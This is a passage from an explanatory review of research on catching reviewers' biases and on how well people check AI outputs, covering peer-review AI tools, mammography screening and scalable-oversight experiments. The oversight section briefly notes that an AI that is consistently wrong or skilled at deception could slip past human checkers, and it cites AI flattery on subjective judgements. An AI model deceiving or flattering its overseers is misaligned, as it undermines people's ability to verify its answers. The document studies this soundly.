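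In the final experiment, participants could correct the ratings they had assessed. Each participant saw their own ratings, which the researchers attributed either to the participant or to an algorithm trained on the participant's decisions. Participants were more likely to make corrections when they thought the ratings were the algorithm's, and as a result the corrected ratings were less biased on average. This matters because seeing more bias helps only if the bias is there. But someone whose ratings were fair to begin with might also have "corrected" them after reading that Airbnb guests discriminate, and the average may not reveal such cases.

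This effect also occurred with real algorithms, so an institution could use it without deceiving anyone. For example, a university could fit a model to a lecturer's past marks, show the lecturer the model's marks for a new set of essays, and ask which marks look unfair. The risk is that the lecturer blames the algorithm. Morewedge observes that people call such bias "algorithmic" even though the algorithm learned it from human decisions. A lecturer who thinks this way may carefully correct the model's marks but go on marking as before.

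It is also uncertain how far the findings apply to professional reviewers. All nine experiments come from the same team, and the participants rated rentals and drivers, not work they had been trained to assess. A referee who has spent days on a paper has more invested in the verdict than someone who has rated a holiday flat, and can probably think of more reasons to defend it. This might make the blind spot larger and the comparison with an algorithm more useful, or it might lead the referee to reject the comparison. Morewedge told Advanced Science News in April 2024 that the work was at an early stage. Settling the question would require an independent replication with graders or referees.

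People may also need someone to tell them which bias to look for, as Celiktutan and colleagues did for their participants. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a 2024 hiring experiment, gave some participants biased recommendations from an algorithm and later asked whether they had noticed a bias. Only 54 had, and 76 had not. If most people overlook a bias in an algorithm's scores when nobody points it out, showing reviewers a model of their own decisions is unlikely to help unless the tool also names the feature behind the bias.

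### Comparing the reasons with the score

Fitted models and matched cases both need many judgements, but comparing the written reasons with the score can give reason to question a single review. The AI infers a score from the text alone and reports the gap between the inferred score and the real one, as in phase 2 of the design by Wang and colleagues.

In their trial, the gap between the referee's 3 and the AI's 6 could have come from an unfair score, polite wording, or a separate grade that the AI did not have. An AI can also misjudge how serious the reviewer thought a flaw was. The score should change only if it is wrong, and the text and score alone do not show what caused the gap. When an AI flags a gap, it is therefore sensible to ask the reviewer what justifies the score. The reviewer might change the score or add the missing reason, which someone can then check against the work.

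Many reviews by the same person can narrow down the possible explanations. Suppose a referee's scores are on average 0.5 below those the AI infers from the text of the reviews for papers from famous universities, and 1.5 below for papers from obscure ones. Being equally polite to everyone would produce the same gap for both groups, so it can't explain the extra point. The referee may have scored papers from obscure universities more harshly than the review text warrants, or may have scored both groups fairly but worded criticism more gently for authors with fewer resources. The AI might also cause the difference, if it reads reviews of certain topics too generously and those topics are more common at obscure universities. The pattern therefore shows a difference between the groups, but not whether the referee's scores are biased.

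A more serious weakness is that biased reviewers can write reasons that fit their scores. The participants in Pronin's police-chief experiment valued whichever background the male candidate had, so their reasons would have supported their choice, and comparing the text with the score would have shown no mismatch. Matched cases would work better here, because the auditor could swap the candidates' backgrounds and see whether the participant's view of what matters also changed.

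Asking reviewers to justify their scores more fully may not solve this. A reviewer who knows that software will compare the score with the written review has an incentive to make them match, and the easiest way is to write a harsher review and leave the score unchanged.

### Consistent errors and irrelevant features

Each of these techniques looks for some inconsistency in what the reviewer has done, and a reviewer can be wrong without being inconsistent. Grader A in the earlier example took six marks off every essay. Matched essays would get matching marks from this grader, a fitted model would show that the marks depended only on quality, and the written comments could be just as severe as the marks. The techniques differ in what they do with other kinds of bias:

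| Bias | Matched cases | Fitted model | Reasons compared with score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes six marks off every essay | Miss it | Misses it | Misses it if the comments are equally harsh |
| Takes six marks off one group's essays | Detect it if the auditor tests that feature | Detects it if the data record the group and the relevant qualities | Detects a gap only if the comments are fairer than the marks |
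| Changes the criteria to suit a favoured candidate | Detect it if the auditor swaps the candidates' qualities | May detect it, given enough similar cases | Misses it |

Comparing Grader A with other graders would show that A is stricter, but not whether A is too strict or the others are too lenient. If the whole department takes off six marks, the comparison would show no difference. The auditor then needs essays whose correct marks are known, and no such marks exist for a criterion such as the novelty of a paper.

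An auditor also has to decide which features are irrelevant, and the AI's calculations cannot settle this. Almost everyone agrees that a host's race should not affect a rental, but other features are more contentious. A technical director who spoke to Holstein and colleagues said that people tend to think first of ethnicity and gender, but that for automated writing evaluation it might be more important to compare native and non-native speakers. Yet a grader is supposed to penalise faulty grammar in an English exam and perhaps should not in a history exam, so the same 4-mark penalty could be correct in one and biased in the other. Similarly, some referees would argue that a laboratory's good record is evidence that its new results are sound, but a conference that hides authors' names has decided not to let referees use that evidence.

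An auditor who relies on intuition to choose which features to test is likely to overlook physical attractiveness. PsyPost's *People readily spot gender and race bias but often overlook discrimination* reports on research into how people react to outcomes biased by gender, race or attractiveness. People seemed to tolerate bias based on attractiveness, but largely because they failed to notice it. Participants judged it much more negatively when the researchers pointed it out. They also judged it more negatively when gender and race were held constant, which left them free to notice attractiveness.

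Testing many features makes false alarms more likely. At the usual threshold of p < 0.05, an auditor who tests 20 features on a fair reviewer should expect about one false alarm. The auditor can guard against this by using a stricter threshold or by repeating any positive test on new cases. It also helps if the institution decides which features are irrelevant before anyone sees the results. Otherwise a flagged reviewer can argue that the feature was relevant after all, and the auditor can keep testing features until one gives a positive result.

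## What changed when reviewers were given AI feedback

An AI tool that finds a fault in a review can improve the review only if the reviewer acts on it. In autumn 2024, the ICLR conference tested whether its reviewers would. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) report the results in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* They sent AI-written comments to randomly chosen reviewers who had just submitted reviews for the 2025 conference, and compared what those reviewers did next with what the others did.

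The ICLR trial mainly measured clarity and engagement: whether referees revised their reviews, whether the revisions were better, and how much referees and authors then wrote to each other. Feedback might make reviews clearer, or raise people's opinion of them, without making the judgements more accurate or less biased.

### The ICLR feedback agent

The tool, called the Review Feedback Agent, read each review together with the paper. It looked for vague criticism (such as saying a paper lacks novelty without mentioning earlier work), questions the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks. The researchers designed it to improve the points a reviewer had already made, not to raise new ones. They did not give it the reviewer's scores, and they instructed it to ignore any comment that mentioned scores.

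The agent used five copies of the language model Claude Sonnet 3.5. Two each drafted comments on the review, a third merged the drafts, a fourth corrected mistakes and removed petty comments, and a fifth put the rest into a standard format. The researchers refined the instructions on 50 poor reviews from the previous year until they were satisfied with the feedback on all 50.

Before releasing any feedback, the system ran four automatic tests. The feedback had to suggest an improvement instead of just praising the referee, address the referee and not the paper's authors, add something to what the referee had written, and follow the format. If the feedback failed, the system started again, and if it failed twice, the referee received nothing. More than 96% of the feedback passed. None of the tests checked whether the feedback was correct. The model did that in the fourth step, when it checked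 its own earlier work against the paper.

To avoid accusing referees wrongly, the agent was allowed to say that a paper already answered an objection only if it was certain and could quote the passage. It therefore rarely did, and most of its comments asked for more detail. So the trial hardly tested whether referees correct false claims about a paper when an AI tool points them out.

The researchers randomly divided 11,553 papers into three equal groups. The agent was to comment on every review of each paper in one group, half the reviews of each paper in another, and none in the third. This put 22,467 reviews in the feedback group and 22,364 in the control group. Referees received the comments about an hour after submitting, knew that a language model had written them, and could ignore them. The only other people who saw the comments were the conference's program chairs, several of whom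 were among the researchers.

The paper's title refers to 20,000 reviews, but 18,946 received feedback. The agent found nothing to improve in 2,692 of the selected reviews, and its feedback on another 829 failed the tests. Thakkar and colleagues say that 7.9% of the selected reviews received no feedback, but the correct figure is 15.7%. Their figure is the share of all reviews in the trial.

### What the referees changed

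*Nature Machine Intelligence* published a later version of the study in 2026. The 2025 version gives these results:

| Outcome | Control group | Feedback group |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews revised | 9.4% | 26.6% of those that received feedback |
| Average change in review length | +7 words | +21 words |
| Referees who changed a score before the authors replied | 7.5% | 8.1% |
| Average length of authors' replies | 807 words | 855 words |
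| Average length of referees' answers to those replies | 110 words | 116 words |
| Referees who changed a score after the authors replied | 30.6% | 31.7% |
| Papers accepted | 30.8% | 32.3% |

After receiving feedback, 27% of referees revised their reviews. This figure is widely reported, but 9.4% of the control group also revised theirs, so the difference is about 17 percentage points. The comparison leaves out reviews that were selected for feedback but didn't receive any, many of which were good to begin with. Even if none of those referees made revisions, the revision rate for the whole feedback group was 22.4%, so the feedback raised the rate by at least 13 points.

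Referees who revised their reviews after receiving feedback added 80 words on average. This figure overstates the effect of the feedback, because people who revise a review usually add to it even without feedback. If control referees who didn't revise added between zero and two words on average, then those who did must have added roughly 55 to 75. The feedback seems to have led more referees to revise, but it doesn't seem to have made each revision much longer.

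Two AI researchers compared 100 revised reviews with the originals, without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. But the pairs came from referees who had adopted more than 60% of the suggestions, and the study did not compare them with revisions by the control group, which may also have been improvements. Zou and Thakkar give the 89% figure in their summary for the conference's blog, *Leveraging LLM feedback to enhance review quality*, but don't mention how the pairs were selected.

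The effects on scores were small. Referees in the feedback group were slightly more likely to change a score before the authors replied, but neither the average change in scores nor the acceptance rate differed significantly between the groups. By a rough calculation, the data are compatible with anything from no effect on acceptance to an increase of about 3 percentage points. Authors and referees wrote 5–6% more to each other, which Thakkar and colleagues interpret as greater engagement. It could also mean that more detailed reviews take longer to answer.

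Two of the paper's examples show how differently referees can use the same kind of prompt. One referee had asked how a method performed on Llama, a family of language models. The agent pointed to a table with results for Llama 2, and the referee changed the question to ask about Llama 3. This removed a mistake but gave the authors a new request to deal with. Another referee had complained that a paper covered only image classification. The agent suggested two questions for the authors, and the referee pasted both into the review word for word. The agent was not supposed to contribute ideas, but some of its text reached the authors as the referee's own.

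Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026) surveyed and interviewed ICLR referees for *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?* They found that referees welcomed help with clarity but resisted suggestions that challenged their authority to judge the paper. This is a bad sign for any tool meant to reduce bias, because it has to challenge referees' judgement.

A newer tool, REVAS, comes a little closer to doing that. ACL Rolling Review, which organises refereeing for several language-technology conferences, offers it to referees to check their draft reviews before they submit them. Since May 2026 it has looked for ten common shortcuts in referees' reasoning, such as dismissing a method because it is too simple or a topic because it is too niche. ACL Rolling Review's *Using the REVAS review assistant tool in the ARR-May cycle* (2026) reports on an earlier version, which flagged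 209 comments in 120 reviews. By REVAS's own measure, the reviews improved after the referees edited them, but a review rewritten to satisfy a program will nearly always get a better mark from that program. The organisers call for a wider evaluation and plan to look at whether authors complain less about their reviews.

### An AI review next to the human ones

AAAI, another large AI conference, used AI to review the papers themselves, rather than the human reviews. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that all 22,977 papers sent for full review at the 2026 conference received one AI review alongside at least two human ones. The AI review was labelled as AI-generated and gave no score or recommendation. The system used OpenAI's GPT-5 to examine each paper in five stages, covering its argument, presentation, experiments, correctness and significance.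 It could run code to check calculations and search the web for related work. It then drafted a review, criticised the draft and revised it. Generating all the reviews took less than a day and cost under $1 per paper.

According to AAAI's *FAQ for the AI Assisted Peer Review Process Pilot Program* (2025), people made all the decisions. The senior committee members and area chairs who decided which papers went forward could read the AI review together with the human ones.

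The main results come from a voluntary survey with 5,834 responses, each about a single review. Respondents rated statements about the review from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). AI reviews did better than human ones on six of nine criteria and worse on three:

| Criterion | AI compared with human reviews |
|---|---|
| Identified technical errors | Better by 0.67 |
| Raised points the respondent had not considered | Better by 0.61 |
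| Was thorough | Better by 0.48 |
| Overemphasised minor issues | Worse by 0.38 |
| Made technical errors of its own | Worse by 0.22 |
| Made wrong or unhelpful suggestions | Worse by 0.11 |

These ratings measure perceived quality. A respondent who thinks a review identified a technical error may be mistaken, especially if the review is long and confidently written. The mix of respondents also differed, with authors supplying 65% of the ratings of human reviews but only 29% of the ratings of AI reviews. An author whose paper a referee has just marked down may not rate that referee's review generously. When Biswas and colleagues compared the ratings separately for authors and committee members, the differences were larger among authors.

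In written comments, the most frequent complaint was that the AI judged novelty and significance poorly. In Stanford HAI's *AI’s Growing Role as Scientific Peer Reviewer* (2026), James Zou, the senior researcher on the ICLR trial, similarly considers AI weaker on subjective judgements, where it can verge on flattery. He considers it strongest on inconsistencies that someone can check, such as a number in a table that doesn't match the text. But King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, found that AI reviews were better than expert human reviews on every measure they could construct.

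In the same survey, 13.8% of referees and other committee members said the AI review had changed their view of the paper, while 55.6% said it had not. However, these answers rely on people noticing what influenced them, and Pronin's research suggests they do this badly. Comparing decisions made with and without an AI review would have been more informative, but AAAI gave every paper one.

The researchers measured the system's accuracy in a separate test. They had a language model plant 783 errors in copies of 120 papers accepted the year before, one error per copy. The full system found 64% of the errors, while a review produced by a single request to a language model found 43%. The system did best on errors of correctness (76%) and worst on errors about a paper's significance (45%). The test counted only the planted errors that the AI found, so a review could list dozens of imaginary faults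 without lowering its score. Errors planted by one language model may also be unusually easy for another to find. The test did not involve human referees, so it cannot show whether reading the AI review would have improved their judgements.

### Reviews written by people with AI help

In *AI-Augmented Peer Review, Collaboration Dynamics, and Human Reviewer Performance*, Livaudais and Iourovitski compared reviews by people, by AI, and by people with AI help. The experiment was presented at the Peer Review Congress, a conference on peer review research. They selected 100 manuscripts in physics, mathematics and machine learning, and randomly assigned 133 participants to be reviewers or meta-reviewers. The meta-reviewers rated the quality of the reviews from 0 to 5. The AI tools tested were GPT-4, Claude Sonnet 3 and Symby, which is tuned for scientific evaluation.

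| AI tool | Tool alone | Tool with a person |
|---|---|---|
| Symby | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| GPT-4 | 3.1 | 3.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 3 | 3.4 | 3.5 |

Every combination of a person and an AI tool got a higher average rating than people working without AI, who averaged 3.3. Adding a person helped some tools much more than others. GPT-4 got the lowest rating on its own but the second highest when paired with people, while Claude's rating barely changed. The researchers work for Symby Labs, which makes the tool that came first.

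The outcome was again perceived quality, which the experiment showed other things can easily affect. The researchers told half of the meta-reviewers that AI might have been involved, and that half gave an average rating of 3.0, compared with 3.7 from the others. This gap is larger than the 0.6 points between people alone and people with GPT-4. Suspicion lowered the ratings even though the meta-reviewers recognised AI-generated reviews with only 39% accuracy. If AAAI's respondents had the same prejudice, the label on the AI reviews would have made them look worse than they were.

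The reviewers' expectations mattered too. The researchers told half of them that AI might augment their reviews, whether or not it did. Reviews from this half scored 3.6 on average, against 3.2 for the rest. Mentioning AI may have been enough to make people write better reviews, perhaps because they expected someone to compare their work with a machine's. The ICLR control group received no feedback, but a trial of AI feedback should give its control group some, such as a generic checklist, to separate the effect of the AI's comments from the effect of feeling watched.

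### AI tools at CHI 2027

CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction, is using AI to prepare and screen papers. Its submissions rose from 3,182 in 2023 to 6,730 in 2026. *AI-Assisted Tools in the CHI 2027 Papers Review Process* (Cox, Tang et al., 2026) describes four tools. The first checks that a submission is complete, and the second matches papers with referees. The third flags papers that chairs may want to reject without review, for example because they reveal the authors' names or use the wrong template. The fourth writes a report on each paper's originality, correctness, novelty, importance and clarity.

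The fourth tool comes closest to judging the research itself. According to CHI 2027's *Papers Review Process* page, if the tool's report suggests that a paper has no realistic chance of acceptance, an associate chair would read both the report and the paper, then decide whether to reject the paper before it reaches referees. Two more senior people would have to confirm a rejection. On 27 August 2026, Crichton (2026), a researcher posting on the social network Mastodon, understood the aim to be rejecting 40–50% of submissions. Two days later, the post by Cox and colleagues listed the report as "not used in CHI 2027 peer review", which contradicts the process page.

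The organisers promise that no AI system will decide whether to accept a paper, and concede that a "human in the loop" is not enough of a safeguard. In the process the page describes, the chair reads a doubtful paper alongside an AI report that suggests rejecting it. The chair may notice the faults the report lists more readily than anything it leaves out. It would help if the chair formed a view before opening the report, but this would use up some of the time the tool is meant to save.

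Cox and colleagues argue that people and automated systems fail in different ways. They cite GPTZero, a company whose software found references to apparently non-existent publications in papers that had already passed human review at NeurIPS and ICLR. They also report that, in testing, their desk-reject tool found similar cases of people missing things. This is evidence that a narrow check can find errors, but none of the four tools examines referees' judgements. After the conference in May 2027, the organisers plan to report how the tools performed.

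### A trial in which the answer arrives later

Breast-cancer screening offers a better test of accuracy because some of the cancers that radiologists miss show up later. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, *The Lancet*, 2026) compared this with AI-supported reading in a randomised trial of about 106,000 women.

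According to the medical information service epocrates, screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, a statistically significant difference. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom the screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups, so the rate of false alarms was no higher with AI. None of the peer-review studies could report a comparable result because they lacked ground truth.

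The percentages depend on interval cancers, which are those that doctors diagnose between one screening and the next. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) gives 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The share detected is

cancers found at screening / (cancers found at screening + interval cancers)

so the figures imply that screening found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. The AI-supported group had 1.4 more cancers found at screening, but only 0.2 fewer interval cancers. If all the extra cancers would otherwise have appeared before the next screening, interval cancers should have fallen by about 1.4 as well. Many of the extra cancers were therefore probably slower-growing ones that a later screening might have found, and a few might never have caused harm. The drop in interval cancers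 was large enough to show that AI-supported screening was not meaningfully worse than the standard method, but too small to show that it was better on this measure.

The trial also cannot show whether radiologists read a scan better when an AI points something out. As Hall (2026) notes in *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*, the AI was used for triage. It sorted the scans by risk, so that one radiologist read most of them and two read the highest-risk ones, and it also marked suspicious areas. Radiologists may have found more cancers because of the marks, because they knew a scan was high-risk, or because they had fewer scans to read and more time for each. To isolate the effect of the marks, a trial would have to sort every scan the same way and show the marks to only half the radiologists.

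This matters little to a hospital choosing between two ways of screening, since it would adopt the whole arrangement, but it matters for peer review because the ICLR agent only gave referees feedback. A conference that wanted to copy the mammography trial would have to use AI to decide which papers need more referees, and it would still have no equivalent of interval cancers for identifying wrong decisions.

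### Measuring a change in bias

The ICLR, AAAI and Peer Review Congress studies did not measure bias. The ICLR agent could hardly have detected it, since it was given no scores and processed one review at a time. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Peer Review in Transplantation Research* cites work in which language models identified referees' biases related to gender, authors' affiliations and anchoring (sticking too closely to a first impression), but a referee may not correct a bias once it is identified.

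Feedback on clarity could make a biased review more persuasive. The ICLR agent asked referees who called a paper unoriginal to name the earlier work it resembled. A fair referee can answer this easily, and one without a good reason may withdraw the criticism. But a referee who dislikes a paper's approach can also find some earlier work to cite, and the area chair then sees a better-supported objection. There was no significant difference in average score changes, but feedback could still have raised some scores and lowered others.

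A conference that already assigns feedback at random could learn more by comparing groups of papers. Suppose that papers in fluent English score 0.6 points higher than other papers without feedback, and 0.4 points higher with it. Because feedback is assigned at random, any real difference in quality between fluent and less fluent papers should be about the same in both halves of the trial. If the sample is large enough to rule out chance, the conference can conclude that feedback narrowed the gap by 0.2 points, without knowing any paper's correct score. It would still need to know whether the original gap was unfair, since referees are supposed to reward clear writing.

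Matched cases avoid this difficulty because the two versions are equally good by design. The reviewer in the earlier example favoured group A by a net 12 percentage points. A researcher could recruit many such reviewers, show half of them AI flags on their past decisions, and give everyone new pairs to judge. If the bias fell to 4 points among those who saw the flags and stayed at 12 among the others, the flags would have removed two thirds of it. The researcher should also look at each reviewer separately, since a group average of 4 points could include people who had overcorrected and now favoured group B.

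## How well people catch the errors of an AI

Researchers can measure how well people catch an AI's errors by using cases with known answers, which peer review lacks. They present a wrong answer as the AI's and count how many people correct it. They also need to count how often people change a right answer, since someone who rejects every answer would catch every error. Before attributing missed errors to automation bias, they need to know whether people would have accepted the same wrong answer from a person.

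### A wrong mark from an AI or a colleague

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) made that last comparison with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw one pupil's exercise, with a list showing which of its five answers were right. The exercise already had a mark of 5 out of 10, which the researchers attributed either to a colleague or to an AI grader. In the harsh version, four answers were right and the work deserved 8; in the lenient version, one was right and it deserved 2. The teachers then gave their own marks, and the researchers measured how far these were from the correct one.

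| Correct mark | Average error if a colleague gave the 5 | Average error if an AI gave the 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 (the 5 is too harsh) | 1.39 | 1.59 |
| 2 (the 5 is too lenient) | 1.94 | 1.82 |

When a mark was too harsh, teachers left more of the error in place if they thought the mark came from an AI. The paper puts the increase at 22%, based on a regression that adjusts for differences between the teachers, such as age, subject and county. The regression estimates the effect of the AI label at 0.302 marks, against a baseline of 1.386. The raw averages differ by only 0.2 marks, or 14%. The margin of error around the adjusted estimate runs from about 0.1 to 0.5 marks, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

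When the mark was too lenient, the label made no statistically significant difference, but the margin of error is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. A separate test found that the label's effect differed between harsh and lenient marks, so teachers seem to have been more willing to accept harshness from an AI than leniency.

The label mattered less than the teachers' general reluctance to change the mark. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would have been 3 marks out. Teachers who thought a colleague had given the harsh mark were still 1.39 out on average, so nearly half of the error remained even without any AI involved. With the AI label, just over half remained. Some of the remaining error may have been deliberate, especially in the lenient version. Several teachers said they take illness, learning difficulties or family circumstances into account, and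 such a teacher might think that one right answer in five deserves more than 2.

Goulas and colleagues suggest that harshness makes an AI look competent. The evidence for this is weak, because teachers rated the grader's ability after giving their own mark and may have been justifying that mark. The paper is also inconsistent. It reports that teachers considered human graders more able than AI in both versions, but its explanation only works if the AI label raised perceived ability in the harsh version.

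The effect was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees, taught humanities or felt confident with technology. Some of the differences between these groups could be due to chance, so the results don't show that younger teachers make worse auditors. Still, they give schools a reason not to assume that the staff most comfortable with technology will be the best at checking it.

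### Checking what an AI has extracted

A more routine check is confirming that an AI has copied the right figure from a document. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) gave this task to 2,784 people. They showed each person ten tables from companies' greenhouse-gas reports, each with a value that an AI had supposedly extracted, and asked whether the value was correct. The researchers had chosen the values themselves and planted errors like those that language models make.

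The researchers randomly varied three features of the task. The first three values were either all right or all wrong, to test whether first impressions of the AI lasted. Some participants had to type in the correct value whenever they rejected one. And some could win a bonus if they were among the most accurate 10%. They then measured performance on the last seven tables, four of which had a wrong value.

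Neither the first impression nor the bonus made a meaningful difference. Having to type in a correction discouraged people from rejecting the AI's values, so they missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct values. Their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%, but the difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for other factors.

Neither accuracy figure is impressive, since someone who rejected all seven values without looking would have scored 57%. How often people caught an error depended greatly on its type:

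| Error in the AI's value | Share of people who caught it |
|---|---|
| Misspelt number, such as two swapped digits | 82% |
| Number from the wrong year or category in the same table | 77% |
| Number that broke the definitions for the task | 31% |

People could have caught the third type of error by using the definitions at the bottom of every screen, but they had to understand the rules and not just compare two numbers. In one table, the value was correct, but recognising this required knowing that there are two ways to count emissions from purchased electricity, and only 21% of people got it right.

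The best predictor of performance was what people thought of AI. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants had answered a survey about AI and automation. Those with more negative attitudes were more accurate because they caught more errors, though they also rejected more correct values.

More than half of the values were wrong, which favoured suspicion, so this result doesn't show that sceptics are always better checkers. Suppose a sceptic catches 75% of errors and wrongly rejects 25% of correct values, while a trusting checker catches 60% and wrongly rejects 10%. If four values in seven are wrong, the sceptic is right 75% of the time and the trusting checker 73%. If only one value in twenty is wrong, the sceptic is still right 75% of the time, but the trusting checker is right 88.5% of the time. An institution might still prefer the sceptic if missing an error is much worse than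 checking a value again.

### Questions the checker cannot answer unaided

The teachers and the table-checkers had all the information they needed, but scalable oversight deals with harder cases. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on such cases, with questions on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers, and the AI chose the right one three times out of four. Participants knew that it was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time".

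In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four questions, then asked the AI whatever they wanted and answered again. Half of them first read two arguments written by an AI, one for each answer. These arguments were a one-round version of debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge.

| Who answered | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People before consulting the AI | 55% |
| People after consulting the AI, without the two arguments | 69% |
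| People after consulting the AI, with the two arguments | 73% |
| The AI alone | 75% |

People did better with the AI than without it, but they would have done at least as well by accepting its answer every time. The two arguments gave no statistically significant advantage overall. They helped when the AI was wrong, but the researchers had not planned that comparison in advance, so it needs confirming. People who read the arguments were also less inclined to follow the AI, which was usually right, and the probabilities they gave for their final answers were further from the truth on average.

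Each of the 192 participants faced one question on which the AI's original answer was wrong, and 72 of them still answered it correctly. In 20 of these cases, the AI gave the correct answer when the participant asked. In 40, the participant caught the AI contradicting itself or worked out the answer from its replies to several questions. Recchia and colleagues point out that looking for contradictions would not work against an AI that is consistently wrong or skilled at deception.

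The second experiment gave people more time and access to independent sources. The researchers paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, participants estimated how likely each answer was to be correct, read the AI's explanation of its choice, and then did about 20 minutes of online research without using chatbots. Half also received a list of points to research, written by the same AI. The list made no significant difference to accuracy, which was 73% with it and 74% without. Experts judged that only about 40% of the suggestions would send a non-expert in a useful direction.

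Participants became more confident in the AI's answers after doing the research, even when the answers were wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias. A wrong answer can contain many true statements, and participants may have become more confident each time they verified one, without finding the error. For example, an explanation of a Lojban sentence might translate nine words correctly and the tenth wrongly.

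A more charitable explanation is that people who look for errors in a usually reliable source and find none have some reason to trust it more. Participants also moved less towards the AI's answer when it was wrong than when it was right, so they weren't following it blindly. Still, if 20 minutes of checking makes people more confident in a wrong answer, knowing that someone has checked an answer is not much reassurance.

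Another ten people researched the questions without seeing the AI's answers. Their average accuracy was also 73%, but their scores ranged from 50% to 90%, and two of them beat all 106 people who had seen the AI's answers. Most of those 106 scored close to the AI's 75%. Ten people are too few to be sure, but seeing the AI's answers may have helped the weakest researchers and held back the best.

A 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues had more encouraging results. People who talked to a language model outperformed both the model and people working alone. In the 2026 conference version of *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalysed the transcripts from that experiment. On factual questions, people who answered correctly had sent the model an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly. The researchers suggest that people often answered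 the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest.

A person and an AI can together outscore either one alone, even if the person never detects a flaw in the AI's reasoning. The person only has to answer the questions they know and accept the AI's answers to the rest. Suppose someone knows the answers to 40 of 100 two-choice questions and guesses the other 60, for an expected score of 70. The AI is right 75% of the time on every kind of question. If the person answers the 40 and accepts the AI's answers to the 60, the team scores 40 + 45 = 85. But if the AI's 75 correct answers include all 40 that the person knows, the team scores 75, the same as the AI alone. The benefit therefore shrinks as AI systems learn more of what people know.

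The transcripts don't prove that people used this strategy, because harder questions probably led to longer conversations anyway. The pattern also didn't appear in questions about long stories, which participants didn't have time to read in full. On those questions, the person and the model must have combined their abilities in some other way.

Recchia's experiments used versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023, which are far weaker than current models. A newer model would get more of the questions right, so it would be even harder to do better than simply accepting its answers. Its remaining errors would probably also be harder to find. Recchia and colleagues caution that they tested only simple methods and that little can be concluded from their results about scalable oversight in general.

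### Discriminatory recommendations

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems to protect fundamental rights, including protection from discrimination. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether oversight achieves this in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024). The 1,411 participants worked in banking or human resources in Italy and Germany. Each made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier taken a test of arithmetic or of repaying money, and participants earned more if they chose people who had done well.

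Some professionals decided alone. Others saw grades from either a "fair" AI, which ignored gender and nationality, or a "generic" one, which favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told those who saw the generic AI's grades that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and the screen showed how it had graded each applicant's gender and nationality.

The professionals were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one. Without AI, they had favoured women and Germans. With the fair AI, the preference for women disappeared but the preference for Germans remained. With the generic AI, they discriminated against women and Italians.

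Gaudeul and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the professionals trusted the AI too little. Even when the AI graded one applicant well above the other, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned more by always following the AI. But weak influence can still bias the outcome, because small shifts that all favour men don't cancel each other out.

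The researchers also say that people overrode the AI to suit their own preferences. Their results support this only in part, because the professionals' preferences affected their choices no more with AI than without it. The fair AI didn't stop prejudiced people from acting on their existing preferences, but it also didn't give them a new way to discriminate, which the researchers had feared.

It is also questionable whether the professionals overlooked the discrimination. They had received a warning about it, and in later interviews participants said they put their company's interests above their own view of fairness. Following the generic AI paid better than deciding alone, so some may have noticed the bias and accepted it. Training people to detect bias would not stop them from accepting it.

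The hiring experiment in *Michael is better than Mehmet* had a more hopeful result. Its 260 participants reviewed an algorithm's scores for job applicants and could change them. For half the participants, the algorithm scored Turkish applicants about 10% lower than equally qualified Germans. These participants changed the scores more than those with the unbiased algorithm did, and on average their changes countered the bias. By a rough calculation from the average corrections, they narrowed the gap between German and Turkish applicants by about 4 points more than the other group did on a 100-point scale, which would have left much of the penalty in place.

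The people who changed the scores most were no more likely than the others to report a bias. They may have seen that individual scores didn't match the applicants' qualifications without recognising the pattern. Correcting a few scores is useful, but someone who doesn't see the pattern can't warn anyone that the algorithm needs fixing.

The experiment also tested for selective adherence, the tendency to follow an algorithm's advice when it matches one's own stereotypes. The evidence for it was weak. Of six correlations between attitudes to Turkish people and the size of the corrections, only one was statistically significant, and it was small. Participants with more negative feelings towards Turkish people were less likely to notice the bias, but this explained only about 5% of the variation.

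People can also follow a biased AI much more closely. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes an experiment by Wilson and colleagues in which 528 people screened résumés with simulated AI that preferred certain races. They followed its recommendations up to 90% of the time. *BiasLab* (2026) adds that people selected applicants of different races at equal rates when they worked without AI. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment stated their own preferences before they saw any advice. This may have made them more independent, but neither experiment tested it.

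### When checking works

A checker's most dependable advantage is knowing something the AI does not. Recchia and colleagues cite Vaccaro and colleagues' review of 106 experiments, which found that people and AI working together generally outperformed either alone when the people were better at the task, but generally did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

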